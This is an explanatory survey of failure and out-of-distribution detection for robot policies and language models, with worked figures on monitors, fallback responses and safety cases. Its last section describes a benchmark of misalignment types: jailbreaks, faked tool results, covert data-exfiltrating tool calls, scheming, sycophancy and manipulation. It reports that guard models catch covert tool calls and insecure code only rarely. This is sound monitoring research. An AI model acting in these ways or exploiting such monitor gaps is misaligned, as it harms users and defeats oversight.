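FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its plans are uncertain. They require both because they reason that a policy can often handle a new situation and uncertainty can be temporary.

FIPER checks for the first sign by applying random network distillation to the policy's observation embedding, its internal summary of the camera images and joint positions. Römer and colleagues found that this worked much better than using raw images, probably because the embedding leaves out visual details that don't affect the policy.

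For the second, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans and divides the space around the robot into cells. For each future step it computes the entropy of the robot hand's planned position,

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of plans that put the hand in cell c. It then adds up the entropies over the steps of the plan. High entropy means uncertain plans.

Suppose the cells are 10 cm wide. If half the plans put the hand 1 m to the left and half put it 1 m to the right, the standard deviation is 100 cm but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the standard deviation is about 23 cm and the entropy is 3 bits. Entropy is therefore higher for the vague set of plans, while standard deviation is higher for the set with two clear options. Valid variety still raises entropy somewhat, since six equally likely and clearly separate options would give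 2.6 bits.

FIPER sums each score over a sliding window. Römer and colleagues calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. These are its results by task with a separate threshold for each time step, the version without a guarantee on false alarms:

| Task | Test runs | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
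|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated arm) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated arm) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real arm) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real mobile robot) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

FIPER catches most failures, but outside the chair task it also interrupts 30% to 56% of the runs that would have succeeded. Requiring both signs is still clearly better than raising an alarm when either one appears, which, with the same kind of threshold, caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes.

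These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the test runs, which include failures. This treats the methods equally, but someone with only successful runs couldn't choose them this way. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 steps long, but no run of the chair task exceeded 22 steps, so FIPER was adding up scores from the start of each of those runs, which its sliding window was meant to avoid.

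The choice between a window and a running total can matter as much as the choice of score. On the T-pushing task, Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes accepted, so 50% is chance. Römer and colleagues got 71% for STAC on the task's published recordings, using a 15-step window and averaging over several thresholds. The running total in the first result probably accounts for part of the difference, because failed runs last longer and so accumulate higher totals.

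### Learning what successful observations look like

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores that need data only from successful runs. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, combines a score with a threshold band that varies over the run. They argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. For example, in a simple task of placing a square on a peg, one policy dropped the square early or late, left it tilted in several ways, or never picked it up.

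The paper's own score, logpZO, was the most consistent. It uses a flow that converts observations from successful demonstrations into vectors resembling Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of a new observation's vector, and a high value means the observation is unfamiliar. With 100 dimensions, familiar observations should average about 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so 170 would be very unusual. logpZO omits the correction an exact likelihood would need for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space, because this is hard to estimate with many dimensions. It can miss an observation whose vector is unusually short, even though Gaussian noise almost never produces one.

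Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They used 2,000 test runs for simulated tasks and 50 for real ones. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but these averages use whichever score did best in each case, so someone who has to choose a score beforehand should expect less. In Römer and colleagues' tests, logpZO averaged 69% and FIPER averaged 78%.

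logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it had to sample 256 plans. STAC was too slow to run on the real robot, and in simulation it usually raised its alarm after the average successful run would have finished.

False alarms became a serious problem when the real robot's surroundings changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, and in the spill task they used a green towel after training with only white and grey ones. With thresholds calibrated on familiar runs, most scores wrongly flagged most successful runs. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs from each new setting worked better, but having to collect those runs defeats much of the purpose of a monitor for unexpected situations.

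Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable if the robot has to work smoothly around people, but if the only goal is a folded towel, the flags are false alarms.

### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

Römer and colleagues ran their three simulated tasks under familiar and changed conditions, such as different block sizes or target positions. The success rates show how well unfamiliar conditions predict failure. The last two columns give balanced accuracy. The second-to-last column is calculated for a hypothetical detector that flags every run with changed conditions and no others.

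| Task | Familiar runs that failed | Unfamiliar runs that succeeded | Perfect detector of changed conditions | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 11% | 57% | 63% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 36% | 59% | 73% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 60% | 29% | 56% | 71% |

On the stacking task, which had 200 familiar and 600 unfamiliar runs, a detector that perfectly identified the unfamiliar runs would flag 384 of the 464 failures, but also 216 of the 336 successes. FIPER predicts failures better than this on all three tasks, even though it can't identify the unfamiliar runs perfectly.

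Detecting unfamiliar conditions is most useful for predicting failure when the policy is reliable under familiar ones. Changed conditions raised the failure rate from 11% to 43% in the sorting task, but only from 60% to 71% in the T-pushing task. For a policy that fails most of the time even under familiar conditions, a monitor for ordinary failures is more useful than an OOD detector.

Agia and colleagues found the same problem with detectors that compare observations with those from successful runs. The box-closing policy succeeded in 41% of runs with unfamiliar box sizes, and all three of these detectors flagged every successful run. STAC flagged 7% of them.

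These labels describe the conditions of a whole run, not single observations. A robot can start in a familiar scene, make a small error and drift into views that no successful run contained. This helps explain why FIPER's unfamiliarity score was higher on average for failed runs in familiar conditions than for successful runs in unfamiliar ones. A run in unfamiliar conditions can also start with a camera image that looks normal. Rotating the rope about its own axis changes how it bends, but the problem appears only when the robot lays down one end and it springs back.

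Unfamiliar observations during a run are better evidence of failure than an unfamiliar starting point, but they are still indirect. Task failure is also different from harm, since a robot can miss its grasp without doing any damage, or trap someone's fingers while successfully closing the box.

### Learning from failures across many tasks

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that also follows written instructions, so one model can attempt many tasks. Unfamiliarity is an even weaker sign of failure for VLAs, because people use them so that robots can do tasks they haven't practised. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed on 80–90% of tasks like those in training and 30–60% of new ones, so a monitor that rejected every new task would discard many successful runs.

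SAFE is a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs. A small network predicts from the activations of the VLA's final layer whether the run will fail. Training needs only one label per run, not the time of the failure. The simpler of SAFE's two versions produces a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these up. Like STAC's total, this sum can only rise, so the method also benefits if failed runs last longer.

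The researchers tested three VLAs in simulation. They held out three of the ten tasks in one benchmark and, in another, one of the four tasks for each robot. Each AUROC below measures how well a score ranks failed runs above successful ones, and is an average over four combinations of model and benchmark.

| Score | Used failed runs? | Tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up single steps | yes | 0.814 | 0.780 |
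| SAFE, with a recurrent network | yes | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | yes | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO | yes | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Random network distillation | yes | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| Spread of ten sampled plans | no | 0.713 | 0.708 |

The distance and density scores normally use only successful runs. For this comparison, the researchers also used failed runs, subtracting each score's value for failed runs from its value for successful ones. The table shows that most of these scores rank runs much less well on new tasks, but not how much worse they would do with successful runs alone.

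Comparing SAFE with scores that need no training runs is a fairer test of the value of failed runs. On new tasks, SAFE's simpler version scores 0.07 higher than the spread of sampled plans. A version of STAC that compares single plans works with three of the four combinations, and on those it averages 0.737 against SAFE's 0.795. The gain from learning about failures is useful but modest. SAFE also adds less than a millisecond per decision, while sampling ten plans slowed one VLA by a factor of 1.5 and another by 2.2.

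The real-robot test used one arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, 780 runs in total. SAFE's simpler version again ranked runs best, but its other version did about as well as nearest neighbours. *SAFE* leaves open whether a detector trained on one kind of robot would work on another, or whether one trained in simulation would work in the real world.

Failed runs can also be used to limit missed failures. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on detecting failures would require both successful and failed runs for calibration. With 99 failed runs, for example, a threshold set at the fifth-lowest peak score would miss at most 5% of new failures from the same distribution. The guarantee would not cover a new kind of failure, and the threshold might also flag many successful runs.

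*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector with bounds on both misses and false alarms. On new tasks, the bounds held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. VLA-TuG learns from the part of a failed run just before the failure, whereas SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including a normal beginning. This change improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. The 86% and 30% figures are best cases, so typical gains may be smaller. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, and the paper includes a public release of 3,180 annotated runs.

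*VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors VLAs fine-tuned for particular tasks, without using failed runs. It uses two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's last-layer features, with the random noise that starts each plan held fixed so that it doesn't affect the score. The second measures whether successive plans agree, adjusted for the robot's speed. The policy has already generated these plans, so the second signal avoids STAC's extra sampling, which takes a lot of computation.

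Whether to train a failure detector on successful runs alone or also on failed ones seems to depend mainly on how varied the robot's work is. For one task in a stable setting, successful runs are easy to collect, and a departure from them is often a sign of trouble. A robot that regularly receives new instructions needs a detector that can distinguish unfamiliar behavior from failure, and training on failed runs from many tasks is the more direct way to teach it that distinction.

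### How early the warning comes

Most of these studies measure the time of an alarm from the start of the run, which doesn't show how much warning it gives. FIPER's average alarm comes at 30% of the longest run's length. That is early if the robot drops the block at 60%, but too late if it drops it at 20%. Sentinel's alarm on the chair came an average of 9.6 seconds after the start. Agia and colleagues say they designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Agia's (2026) dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, includes Sentinel but describes its monitoring methods as detecting "impending failures".

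A detector's average alarm time can also be early because it raises alarms indiscriminately. FIPER flagged 56% of successful T-pushing runs, so some of its early alarms on failed runs may have been unrelated to the coming failure. Römer and colleagues try to account for this with a version of balanced accuracy that gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. A detector that flags every run immediately scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm. FIPER scored 0.83 on the chair task, but only 0.54 on sorting and 0.55 on T-pushing.

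Measuring warning time properly requires someone to mark when each run went wrong. *SAFE* does this for failed runs in simulation, marking when a person would say that the robot had failed or needed help. The paper reports that its method can raise alarms early in a run, potentially before that moment. But its comparison uses the average alarm time, which can hide late warnings. If two runs both fail halfway through and the alarms come at 10% and 80%, the average is 45%, which is before the failures even though the second alarm came after its robot had failed.

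## Responding to an alarm

An alarm helps only if the response leads to a better result than carrying on would have. That depends on the machine and its surroundings as well as on the detector.

| Response | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Abstain, or give no output | Someone or something else deals with the input, and the delay does no harm |
| Slow down or stop | There is room to stop, and standing still is not dangerous |
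| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can cope from the current state and doesn't depend on the part that failed |
| Ask a person or a stronger system | A better answer arrives in time, and the wait is safe |
| Adapt and continue | The new situation resembles a familiar one in the ways that matter for the task |

Abstaining works for a classifier that sorts medical scans, because a radiologist can read the ones it leaves unlabelled. A policy can't abstain in the same way, since a moving car keeps moving when its network outputs nothing. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, unless it is holding something heavy above a person. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision.

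Suppose a car's monitor raises an alarm, and a crash costs 100,000 units. With these invented probabilities, the best response depends on the road:

| Response | Cost of delay | Crash risk, quiet street | Expected cost | Crash risk, motorway | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0.5% | 500 | 0.5% | 500 |
| Stop in the lane | 20 | 0.01% | 30 | 2% | 2,020 |
| Let a simple controller drive slowly to a safe place | 5 | 0.1% | 105 | 0.1% | 105 |

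Stopping is the best choice on the street, but on the motorway it costs four times as much as ignoring the alarm.

The simple controller in the last row is a fallback. It does less than the policy, so engineers can analyse it more easily, but it can recover from only some states. For example, a fallback that keeps a car in its lane can't help once the car is skidding. The fallback also needs its own source of information. If a dirty camera caused the alarm, a fallback that steers by the same camera is no safer than the policy. The system should hand control back to the policy only at a lower score than the one that triggered the switch. Otherwise, a score hovering near the threshold could make the two controllers alternate.

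*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a related safety filter for reinforcement learning, which modifies or overrides the agent's plan when harm seems likely. The filter can therefore intervene in familiar situations too.

### When help is worth its cost

If help always prevents the failure, an agent should ask for it when

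p · C > h,

where p is the probability that the policy fails if it carries on, C is the cost of that failure and h is the cost of help. If a failure costs £40 and help costs £2, the agent should ask when p is above 5%. Experts fail too, so a more realistic rule is (p − q) · C > h, where q is the probability of failure with help. If q is 3%, the agent should ask when p is above 8%.

A raw OOD score can't take the place of p. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 20 is not a probability, and rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't make it one. Someone has to find out how often the policy fails at each score, for example from 1,000 supervised runs in which the robot carried on regardless:

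| Score (high means unfamiliar) | Runs | Failures | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 10 to 20 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Above 20 | 50 | 15 | 30% |

If help always works, the 5% rule means asking whenever the score is above 10. Over these runs, that would cost £720 (£400 for 200 requests and £320 for the eight remaining failures). Never asking would cost £1,280, and always asking would cost £2,000. A more robust policy might fail in only 3% of the runs with scores above 20, and it should then never ask, even though its inputs are just as unfamiliar.

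The failure rates in the table are estimates. Nine failures in 150 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 11%, so the true rate for the middle row could be above or below the 5% threshold. The table also covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that occurred during those runs, and a new kind with the same score may be far more dangerous. Once the robot starts asking for help, the runs where it asks no longer show whether it would have failed without help. Keeping the table up to date requires letting the robot continue in some of those cases, under supervision.

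### YRC-Bench

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing scores indicate when an agent should ask for help. They call the problem Yield-or-Request Control (YRC) and published their test suite as *YRC-Bench* (2025). A weaker agent, the novice, learns tasks on its own and then faces harder or altered versions of them. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The expert is available only at test time, so the novice can't learn from experience when to ask for help.

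The results cover 19 environments: three small grid worlds, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks with written instructions. In one grid world, the novice learns to find a key and open a door on a 5×5 grid and is tested on an 8×8 grid. The games get harder at test time, and the robot-arm tasks use new shapes and colours. The experts are other trained policies or, for the robot arm, hand-written rules. Novices earned less than half of the expert's reward on the test tasks.

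Help reduces the reward at each step under expert control:

r_t(α) = R(s_t, a_t) − α · G/T

Here R is the ordinary reward, G is the expert's average total reward, T is the average length of its episodes and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty for using the expert. The penalty applies only on steps where the expert acts. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and α is 0.5, each expert step loses 0.1 points, so leaving every step to the expert would lose half of the reward it earns. Because users will disagree about how large the penalty should be, Danesh and colleagues measured the average reward at several values of α and took the area under the resulting curve.

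They compared three ways of deciding when to ask:

- **Confidence scores.** These use the novice's action logits. The five versions are the largest logit, the largest probability, the gap between the two largest probabilities, negative entropy and negative energy. The novice asks when its confidence is below a threshold.
- **Deep SVDD.** This uses the distance from a learned centre. Danesh and colleagues tried it on the raw observation, the novice's hidden features, its action probabilities and every combination of these, which makes seven versions. They left all other settings at the software's defaults.
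- **Random requests.** The novice asks with a fixed probability at every step, whatever the situation.

The thresholds and the request probability need tuning, which is hard without the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by training a weakened novice, with half the training or a tenth of the demonstrations, and running it on the training tasks. The full novice does well on those tasks, so it can stand in for the expert. They then tried 11 thresholds and chose the one that gave the highest reward. This avoids estimating p explicitly, because the best threshold already reflects how often failures follow a given score, at least in the simulation.

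No method consistently beat the others. In an earlier version of the paper, even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments, and random requests beat more elaborate methods in several. That version had confidence scores ahead of Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but the revised version has them ahead in one, behind in two and tied in 16. Danesh and colleagues still suggest trying confidence scores first because they need little computation, and the ties are enough to support that.

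It is a weak test of OOD detection in general, since Deep SVDD was the only detector of its kind tested and its settings were not tuned. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of when the novice asks for help. One says it asks when the distance is large, and the other says it asks when the score is below the threshold. If the score was a plain distance and the code followed the second description, the novice asked for help in the most familiar states.

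To estimate the best achievable result, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a coordination policy on the test tasks with the expert present. This "oracle" is near-optimal at best, but even its weakest version beat every ordinary method in all five robot-arm tasks. The lead ranged from 14% when packing boxes (0.83 against 0.73) to 40% when stacking blocks. Ordinary methods came close in three environments, including the one with the key and door, where the largest-logit method matched the oracle.

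They then examined which part of the ordinary methods was to blame. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks instead of simulated ones helped little in most environments, but replacing the threshold rule with a trained network helped substantially in 10 of 19. They conclude that a threshold on one number is too simple and recommend searching among richer rules. This fits the cost rule, because a confidence score may reflect the probability of a mistake but not its cost. For example, an agent can be equally unsure at two junctions even though a wrong turn wastes three steps at one and ends the game at the other.

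The oracle also did better in 15 of 19 environments when its inputs included the raw observation. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained to act alone doesn't develop much easily extractable information about when it needs help.

Asking for help is easier in the benchmark than it would be in practice, because the simulated experts answer every request, perform well and always impose the same penalty for asking. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't build a weakened novice that performed about as well on the training tasks as the real novice did on the test tasks. Someone deploying an agent couldn't check this beforehand, so tuning with a weakened novice may work less well for them.

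### Asking for an analogy

An unfamiliar object doesn't always call for a new movement. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, had a robot ask which familiar object the new one corresponds to. If it has handled pens but never a pencil, "match pencils with pens" may be all the help it needs. The method works as follows:

1. The robot compares its policy's embedding of the current observation with those of the training observations, and flags the observation if their cosine similarity is too low. (As printed, the formula uses the least similar training observation, though the most similar one is presumably what they meant.)
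2. An expert describes the correspondence by choosing from a set of templates.
3. The robot takes from each training demonstration the moment when its arm was in the most similar position. It ranks these moments by how well the matched objects overlap in the two images, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.
4. It generates the policy's plans for the best matches. If the plans still fall into different groups, such as sweeping up and sweeping down, it asks the expert to refine the description.
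5. Once the plans agree, it averages the embeddings of the best matches and gives the policy that average in place of the real observation.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with two tasks. In the first, the robot sweeps recyclable rubbish one way and organic rubbish the other, after training on crumpled paper and M&Ms. In the second, it drops a pen or marker into a mug. The new objects were crisps, a napkin and drawing pins for sweeping, and a pencil, a battery and a wooden block for the mug. The table shows the gain in success rate over the unaided policy, in percentage points, with ten runs per object and background.

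| Condition | Sweeping | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and background | +15 | +25 |
| Familiar objects, new background | +20 | +90 |
| New objects | +76 | +76 |

Retrieving similar observations without an expert worked much less well on new objects. It succeeded in 33% or 37% of sweeping runs, depending on the features used for matching, and in none of the mug runs. The expert's answer clearly matters, but in the sweeping task it also provides part of the solution. Nobody can tell from the robot's training images that drawing pins are recyclable, so an expert who matches them with paper is also telling the robot which way to sweep.

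The robot asked for help an average of 5.2 times per run when sweeping crisps and 3.4 times when handling the battery. Gupta and colleagues consider this infrequent because a run has 80 or 120 steps, but a person may find answering five questions about one piece of rubbish more work than sweeping it up. The robot also asked 3.8 times per run about the familiar crumpled paper. Many requests therefore had little to do with new objects.

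Acting on an analogy is risky because the policy receives an average of old observations, so anything missing from them, such as a hand reaching for the mug, is also missing from its input. Gupta and colleagues assume that only the objects and the background colour change. They acknowledge that the method fails when a new object needs a new kind of movement, and suggest that the robot then ask for a demonstration.

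### Late alarms and tired operators

Help that comes too late has little value, even when failure is very likely. An early request might reduce the probability of failure from 20% to 2%, which is worth £7.20 at the earlier cost of £40 per failure. A late one might reduce it from 95% to 93%, which is worth £0.80, less than the £2 that help costs. An agent that waits until it is nearly certain of failing may therefore ask too late for the help to be worth its cost.

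How quickly a monitor must raise an alarm in a moving vehicle depends on the vehicle's speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the first unfamiliar image arrives 60 metres from an obstacle, the monitor has one second to raise the alarm. If the monitor averages scores over a window and takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car will travel 50 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. Slower but more accurate monitors, such as some of those for robot arms, may suit a stalled gripper, but they would react too late for this car.

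Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms, and when unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false anyway. Operators who keep finding nothing wrong tend to stop checking carefully, which is known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a low threshold catches 90% of dangerous situations but operators respond properly to only half of the alarms, while a high threshold catches 70% and they respond properly to 95%. Operators then respond properly in 66.5% of dangerous situations with the high threshold and 45% with the low one, even though the low threshold catches more when the detector is tested alone.

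Using two thresholds can ease this conflict. A mild alarm triggers a minor automatic response, such as slowing down, which also leaves more time to respond. Only a stronger or more persistent alarm interrupts a person. This works only where slowing down is safe.

### What a safety case needs

In safety-critical industries, developers often have to justify these choices in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument applies only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions for which its developers claim it is safe, so they need a way to know when the system has left it. Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection can contribute to a safety case.

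Leaving that domain is different from leaving the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign reader built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the rare sign because the training data contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of its training settings. A detector that measures distance from the training data could easily miss this last kind of failure, so the safety case needs separate evidence about ordinary errors.

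Hodge and colleagues want developers to state measurable requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also expect evidence that the data cover the intended domain and that independent testers have checked the model. For operation, developers need a plan for how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix the cause.

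The detection requirement should be based on the harm the system could cause. Suppose dangerous unfamiliar situations arise once in 1,000 hours and one in ten would end in a crash without intervention, which makes one crash per 10,000 hours. If the target is one per 100,000 hours, the detector and the fallback together must prevent 90% of these crashes. If the detector raises the alarm in time in 95% of cases and the fallback then works 95% of the time, they prevent just over 90%. If the fallback works only 80% of the time, even a perfect detector can't meet the target, so evidence about the detector alone can't show that the system is safe enough.

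The detector's design also affects the argument. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which use the model's own features, from "wrappers", which run a second algorithm around the model. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends closely on the model it monitors, so one fault can affect both. A wrapper can give a more independent check, but it adds a component that also needs evidence.

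The safety case still needs checking after the system is approved for deployment, because its assumptions can turn out to be wrong. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log violations of its requirements while it operates, and developers to maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use. If the logs in the example showed a dangerous situation every 200 hours instead of every 1,000, the same detector and fallback would allow about one crash per 20,000 hours. That is five times the target rate, and developers could learn this from the logs long before the first crash.

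## Detecting unfamiliar conversations with language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from much of the public web, so it is hard to say what its training data don't cover. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes such training collections as difficult to audit. It also notes that a model may predict new text well because the text resembles something in the collection, so a good prediction doesn't show that the text was in the collection. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) adds that it is unclear how to measure a text's distance from such a collection.

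Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating only a smaller dataset from a later stage of training as familiar, such as the legal documents used to fine-tune a model or the conversations used to train a safety classifier. A recipe is then out of distribution for the legal model, even though its pretraining data probably included thousands of recipes.

### Perplexity

The simplest score for text is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens on average. For a text x of T tokens, it is

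exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)), summing over t = 1 … T

High perplexity means the text is unfamiliar to the model. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if each token were picked from five equally likely options.

Rare wording can raise perplexity without a change of subject. Suppose a model gives each word of "The doctor prescribed some painkillers" a probability of 0.2. If "analgesics" replaces "painkillers" and gets a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises from 5 to 12.6, although the sentence means the same thing.

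### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent

Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio reduces this problem, but they had to train a separate background model for it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, instead use the pretrained model from which the fine-tuned one was made:

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

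Here a high value means the text is unfamiliar, the reverse of Ren and colleagues' ratio. Take a model fine-tuned on questions from bank customers, and two invented messages of four tokens each:

| | "Remittance tardy, kindly expedite" | "Will it rain tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, pretrained model | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Probability per token, fine-tuned model | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned model | 25 | 10 |
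| Logarithm of the ratio | −5.5 | 2.8 |

Perplexity wrongly ranks the banking message as less familiar than the weather question. The ratio ranks them correctly because fine-tuning raised the probability of the banking message and lowered that of the weather question.

Using the pretrained model in this way assumes that unfamiliar inputs will be ordinary human language. The results are good where that is true. These are AUROCs for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

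| Familiar / unfamiliar | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts / sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts / whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of voice request / two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| 150 kinds of request / requests of no known kind | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Company emails / spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages / spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

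The 0.008 is mostly due to length. A text's likelihood is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token, and the newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences. Perplexity averages over tokens and would probably have done better. There are also strong alternatives to the ratio. An earlier method that measures distances between the features of a much smaller language model got 1.000 and 0.990 on the two film-review tests. For the 150 kinds of request, a Mahalanobis detector that used the class labels reached 0.982.

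The ratio did worse than likelihood on text-message spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings and so isn't ordinary language. A larger Llama did worse still, with an AUROC of 0.810. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the comparison model on real spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but such fine-tuning requires examples of what the detector should catch.

The ratio also performs poorly on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.13 at detecting general yes-or-no questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had the model answer first, because its answers to unfamiliar questions are often strange. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, for example, it did needless arithmetic and answered "30". The ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, this version got 0.13,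 while the ratio for the answer alone got 0.89. Finding out which version suits a particular model would require unfamiliar questions to test it on.

Other researchers disagree about how useful the ratio is. Jin and colleagues found in 2022 that it did worse than their method, but they used GPT-2, a much smaller model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that the ratio beat that method on all three sets of requests they tested, and they credit their larger models. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that running two models takes too much computation and that the pretrained model may not cover every anomaly. The first objection seems overstated for a company that already runs the fine-tuned model, since the ratio needs only one extra pass through the pretrained model. The second is consistent with the result on misspelled spam. The main comparison in *Trust The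 Typical* leaves out the ratio, so it doesn't test the earlier results.

### Testing monitors on unforeseen misbehaviour

Companies often run a guard model alongside a chatbot to label conversations safe or unsafe. The guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model. It learns from examples, so it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its developers didn't foresee. Testing for this weakness in existing guard models is difficult because their training data already cover so many known failures.

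Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), supplies 85,164 conversations with safe or unsafe labels. It leaves out seven kinds of misbehaviour and uses them as tests:

- **Jailbreaks.** The user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant answers.
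- **Missing tools.** The assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent software function worked.
- **Hidden tool calls.** The assistant secretly does something else, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger.
- **Insecure code.** The assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming.** The assistant's reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being caught.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
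- **Controlling.** The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

The prompts are unfamiliar in the first four tests, while only the responses are unfamiliar in the last three. Feng and colleagues used a language model to check whether the guard model's training data included the kinds of conversation used in the tests. It matched 7.8% of the training conversations to the description of the "controlling" test, and less than 3% to the description of any other test. They attribute most of these matches to errors by the checking model.

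They tried four types of OOD detector:

- **An ensemble.** Five guard models score the conversation, and the highest score counts.
- **Perplexity.** A language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations supplies the score.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** The score is the distance between the guard model's activations at the last token and a single Gaussian fitted to the safe conversations.
- **A direct question.** A general instruction-following model estimates how certain it is that the conversation complies with a set of written rules.

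The ensemble replaces the single guard model. The other scores can be added to the guard model's:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the monitor caught, so they needed no examples from the seven tests. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 9. A conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 95 totals 10.5 and triggers an alarm, while one with a guard score of 3 and a distance of 55 totals 8.5 and doesn't. The monitor can therefore flag a conversation that the guard model scores as harmless, but only if it is unusual enough.

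Every threshold is set to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations flagged using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Test | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
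| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out tests | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

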